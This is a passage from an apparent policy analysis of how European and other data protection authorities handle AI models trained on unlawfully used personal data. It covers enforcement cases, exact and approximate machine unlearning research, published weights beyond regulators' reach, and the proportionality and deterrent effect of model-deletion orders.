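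The court therefore never decided whether the training was lawful. The published terms covered the posts but not any version of Grok that X had already trained on them. noyb, which filed complaints in nine countries, objected that the authority had focused on safeguards and X's lack of cooperation instead of the legality of the processing. The Irish authority opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025.

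In March 2023 the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, then restored it with clearer notices and a way to object to training. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, partly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying a legal basis and had told people too little about it. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign, but did not order it to delete any model. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

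The temporary ban achieved more than the fine because it took effect at once and OpenAI changed the service to get its Italian users back. Neither measure changed what the existing models had learned.

### Grounds and sources of data

| Case | Main ground | Origin of the data | Fate of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | deception | survey through a converted research app | authority ordered destruction |
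| Everalbum | deception | photo storage app | authority ordered destruction |
| OkCupid | deception | dating site | Clarifai reported deletion |
| Scatter Lab | purpose and consent | message analysis apps | company promised destruction |
| Kakao Pay and Alipay | consent | payment service | authority ordered destruction |
| X | safeguards; no ruling | social network | no order |
| OpenAI | legal basis and transparency | mostly the public web | no order |

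Of the seven cases, only Scatter Lab's rested substantially on a change of purpose, and the commission also relied on inadequate consent. All three American cases were based on deception. None of the seven involved data that researchers had collected for a study and a company had later put into a product. Cambridge Analytica is the closest, since an academic adapted his laboratory's app, but he collected the data for a client.

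This is only weak evidence that purpose limitation cannot work against such companies, because no authority in these cases tried it on research data. It suggests that authorities prefer other grounds when they have them. To show deception, an authority needs a promise and a fact that contradicts it, whereas to show incompatibility it must make a judgement about five factors, which a company can dispute for years. The IQVIA decision in Italy followed the same pattern. It imposed a fine for lack of a legal basis and made no finding on compatibility.

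None of the three orders to destroy a model came from an EU authority. American law made such orders easier, because the FTC treats a model as the proceeds of deception and does not have to show that the weights contain personal data.

### Supervision without sanctions

Formal cases are a small part of what regulators do. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September that it had dealt with companies, including Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, over about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Most of these engagements ended in recommendations. In its report, the Commission likens these voluntary reviews to a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for testing products under a regulator's supervision.

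Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that AI accounts for a quarter of the authority's dealings with companies, and generative AI for 79% of that share. Woollacott (2026) notes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that transparency came up in 72% of the supervisors' decisions. Some companies had not told people about the processing beforehand, for reasons they thought legitimate, such as not helping fraudsters evade a detection system. The authority replied that telling people afterwards cannot make up for this.

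Supervision depends less on companies coming forward than it may seem. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* reports that there were 1,222 engagements in 2025, 498 of them with multinational technology companies, and that the authority began 57% of these. The authority would still have little reason to contact a mid-sized maker of call-centre software.

In March 2025 LinkedIn told the Data Protection Commission that it would train generative models on European members' data from November. According to the commission's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026), LinkedIn then reduced the kinds of data it would use and the period they covered, improved its notices and its measures to exclude users under 18, and added filters for sensitive material such as trade union pages. Within five months of starting, it must also report on how well the safeguards work. The commission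 stressed that it had neither approved the training nor found it compliant. Its recommendations covered transparency, data minimisation, sensitive data and children, but it did not publish a view on whether training a model is compatible with running a professional network.

Several global technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach through users' email and chat accounts. On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) announced that the companies had committed not to do so. The Commission called such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR, partly because the people who write to an agent's user do not know that the agent exists. Several companies also promised not to train on special categories of data. The Commission did not name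 or fine any of the companies, but said it would take further action where necessary.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has taken a similar course. SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection* lists ten companies, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that agreed in October 2026 to improve transparency, people's rights and their checks on safeguards. The ICO reserved formal investigation for X.AI, over Grok's potential to produce harmful content.

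These agreements have a great advantage over every order in the table, because the companies made most of the changes before training, and data left out of a model does not have to be removed later. But the negotiations were unpublished, so they set no precedent. Other companies cannot learn which purposes the authority considered incompatible, and the people affected cannot check whether the unnamed companies do what they agreed to.

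The Irish authority has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018, including €530.77 million in 2025, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*. Almost all of the 2025 total was a single €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring data to China. TikTok has appealed against that fine, and LinkedIn has appealed against one of €310 million, according to Maples Group's *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*. An Irish fine becomes payable only when a court has confirmed it, so a company that appeals can postpone payment for years.

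### Exact unlearning

If the authority in the dementia case orders the company to remove the volunteers' recordings from its model, the company will have no file to delete, because their influence is spread across the model's weights. A sure way to remove it is to train a new model from scratch without the recordings. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), Finck and Biega counted removal among the main practical obstacles because it involved considerable expense and environmental harm.

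Exact unlearning reduces those costs by organising the training differently. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) described the standard method. The developer divides the training data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. All the models respond to each new input, and the system combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Since each record has influenced only one model, the developer can remove its influence by retraining that model without it.

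With 20 shards of equal size, deleting one record means retraining 5% of the system. The saving shrinks quickly if requests come from all over the dataset. If 50 records are chosen at random, the chance that none of them is in a given shard is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. On average, the developer therefore has to retrain about 18.5 of the 20 shards, or 92% of the system. Handling the 50 requests together still takes less compute than handling them one by one, but only slightly less than retraining the whole system.

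A breach of purpose limitation usually concerns a whole dataset, so the amount of retraining depends heavily on how the company divided its data. If the company had spread the 10,000 recordings at random, each of the 20 shards would hold about 500 of them and it would have to retrain every model. If it had kept them in a shard of their own, it could switch off one model and leave the other 19 untouched. It would need to train a new model only if it wanted a replacement, using voices it had obtained properly.

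Sorting shards by source usually makes the system less accurate than one model trained on everything, because each model learns from only a small part of the data. If all the elderly speakers are in one shard, the other 19 models will outvote the only one trained on their speech. The company would need a better way of combining the answers, such as giving more weight to the model trained on similar voices. If it later distilled the 20 models into one small, fast model for its customers, the sources would no longer be separated.

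Large language models rarely work this way, but researchers have tried a related design. *FlexOlmo* (2025), led by the Allen Institute for AI, lets data owners train separate modules on their own data and join them to a shared model. An owner can later withdraw its module, and the rest needs no retraining. This works only if the shared part was never trained on the data an owner may want to withdraw.

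A developer cannot add such a structure after training, so it does not help an authority that finds the recordings mixed into an ordinary model. But a developer that keeps data with doubtful permissions apart can easily comply with an order, which gives regulators good reason to ask about this separation during supervision, before training starts.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate methods modify the finished model. A common one trains the model in reverse on the unwanted examples, so that it gets worse at predicting them, while ordinary training on other data preserves its general abilities. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original training, but it is hard to establish what the model has lost.

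Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built *TOFU* to test whether specific data can be removed from a trained model. They trained a model on biographies of 200 invented authors, which could not occur in any other training data, and then tried to remove some of them. None of the standard methods they tried produced a model that behaved like one trained without those biographies.

In *MUSE*, from the same year, Shi, Lee and colleagues tested eight methods for removing news articles or the Harry Potter books from language models trained on them. Most of the methods reduced word-for-word repetition, but only one avoided serious leaks about which texts had been in the training data. The methods often damaged the models' general abilities. They also worked poorly when handling several requests in a row or deleting large amounts of data, as removing an entire research dataset would require.

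Deleted information can also return after a model passes a test for its removal. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) stored the weights of supposedly cleaned models with less numerical precision, a routine way to reduce the computing resources needed to run them. For unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the share of unwanted knowledge that remained rose from 21% to 83%. These methods had changed the weights so slightly that rounding undid much of the unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others. The models regained 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning, which would have been very unlikely if the information had been removed.

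Some later work is more encouraging. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) suppresses the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trains a fresh model to imitate the suppressed one. The fresh model resisted attempts to recover the knowledge about as well as a model trained on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing. An order requiring even 60% of the computing needed to retrain a large model would still be severe.

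These experiments used language models, and speech recognisers may behave differently. Still, before accepting a developer's claim to have "unlearned" a dataset, an authority should ask which method the developer used and who tried to recover the data. The EDPB's standard for anonymous models would be a sensible test. This test matters most for published weights, which anyone can round or retrain.

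The company took the recordings so that its software would understand hesitant, elderly callers, and the software might keep that ability even if the volunteers' details were perfectly erased. Unlearning methods mostly target particular facts or passages, so they can remove what volunteer 4,071 said about her street while leaving the skill the model acquired from her speech. The GDPR protects her personal data but not that skill, so an erasure order would not necessarily remove the commercial benefit. Only retraining without the recordings, or deleting the model, would do that.

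### Copies that nobody can recall, and companies abroad

All these remedies depend on somebody controlling the model. If the company in branch B had published its fine-tuned weights, an authority could order the company to take them down but could not reach the people who had already downloaded them. The FTC could demand that Cambridge Analytica list everyone who had received its data, but a public download page produces no such list. The LLaMA leak showed how quickly copies spread even when a developer screens applicants.

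In January 2025 the Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data through its chatbot. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but DeepSeek's published weights stayed on Hugging Face, where anyone in Italy could still download and run them. The order concerned the chatbot, so leaving the weights online did not violate it. An order against the weights would have had to go to every site and company that held a copy.

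If a developer is outside the EU, an authority must first establish whether the GDPR applies to it. The GDPR applies to a foreign company with no EU office if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU, or to monitoring their behaviour there. Suppose an American firm downloads the dementia recordings, trains its software in Texas and sells it only to American call centres. The firm offers the volunteers no goods or services, and it is doubtful that training on old recordings counts as monitoring them. The GDPR might therefore not apply to the firm, though the university would still be answerable in the EU for publishing the recordings.

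Even where the law applies, a fine is hard to collect abroad. Clearview AI built its face search from photographs it scraped from the web. The French, Greek and Italian authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The authorities also ordered it to stop collecting such data or to delete what it had. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, argued that the GDPR did not apply to it and did not pay. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, because managers who travel to Europe might be easier to reach than the company's money. In Britain, Clearview had a £7.5 million fine overturned on jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal ruled against it on that point the same month.

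Authorities have more influence over foreign developers that want European customers. DeepSeek, for example, gave commitments to the ICO, and the Irish authority has supervised it. An authority can also act against an importer. If the American firm sold software with the volunteers' names in its weights to 200 call centres in the EU, authorities could order each of them to stop using it, and the firm would lose the market without paying a fine.

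### Proportionality and deterrence

An authority must choose a measure that is appropriate, necessary and proportionate. In branch A, the case for deleting the company's model is strong if the company trained it only on the dementia recordings, because everything the model can do came from the breach. Deletion would take away only what the company should never have had. Its customers would have to find other software, but that would be a modest inconvenience.

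Deletion is harder to justify if a large developer mixed the 3,300 hours of recordings into a million hours of other speech, where they would make up about a third of 1% of the total. Destroying the model would waste a great deal of lawful work, and much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the breach, such as deaf people who rely on the model for captions. The volunteers would gain little more than they would from a milder order, especially if nobody could extract anything about them from the model. An authority that ordered deletion here would probably lose in court.

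An authority could instead fine the developer, forbid it to use the recordings again, and set a date by which it must replace the model with one trained without them. Large developers replace their models often, so this order would cost them much less than destroying the model immediately. The order would also need to ban distilling the old model into the new one, or the new model would still benefit from the recordings.

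However, considering only each dataset's share of the training data creates a perverse incentive. A developer that takes 300 datasets without permission, each a third of 1% of the total, could argue every time that the dataset is too small to justify deletion. Authorities can avoid this by counting all the unlawful sources together and by treating a pattern of carelessness as a reason for a stronger measure. They would need to know what the sources were, which depends on the developer's records.

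How well the threat of deletion deters a company depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. If recording its own elderly speakers would cost the call-centre company €1 million, and it puts the chance of getting caught at 3%, then using the volunteers' recordings is cheaper on average unless the total sanction exceeds about €33 million. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover below €500 million is €20 million, and authorities seldom impose the maximum. Losing the model and the contracts that depend on it could make up the difference, but an order to erase only the recordings would add almost nothing.

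So far, there is little evidence that deletion orders deter companies. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt, Everalbum had closed its app, and Clarifai had already held OkCupid's photos for 12 years. These cases suggest that the orders come late. The evidence is stronger for measures that threaten a launch. X gave way within days of the Irish application to the High Court, OpenAI changed ChatGPT to get back into Italy, and LinkedIn and the unnamed companies of December 2026 altered their plans before training. A delay costs a company money immediately, while a deletion order may apply to a model it has already retired.
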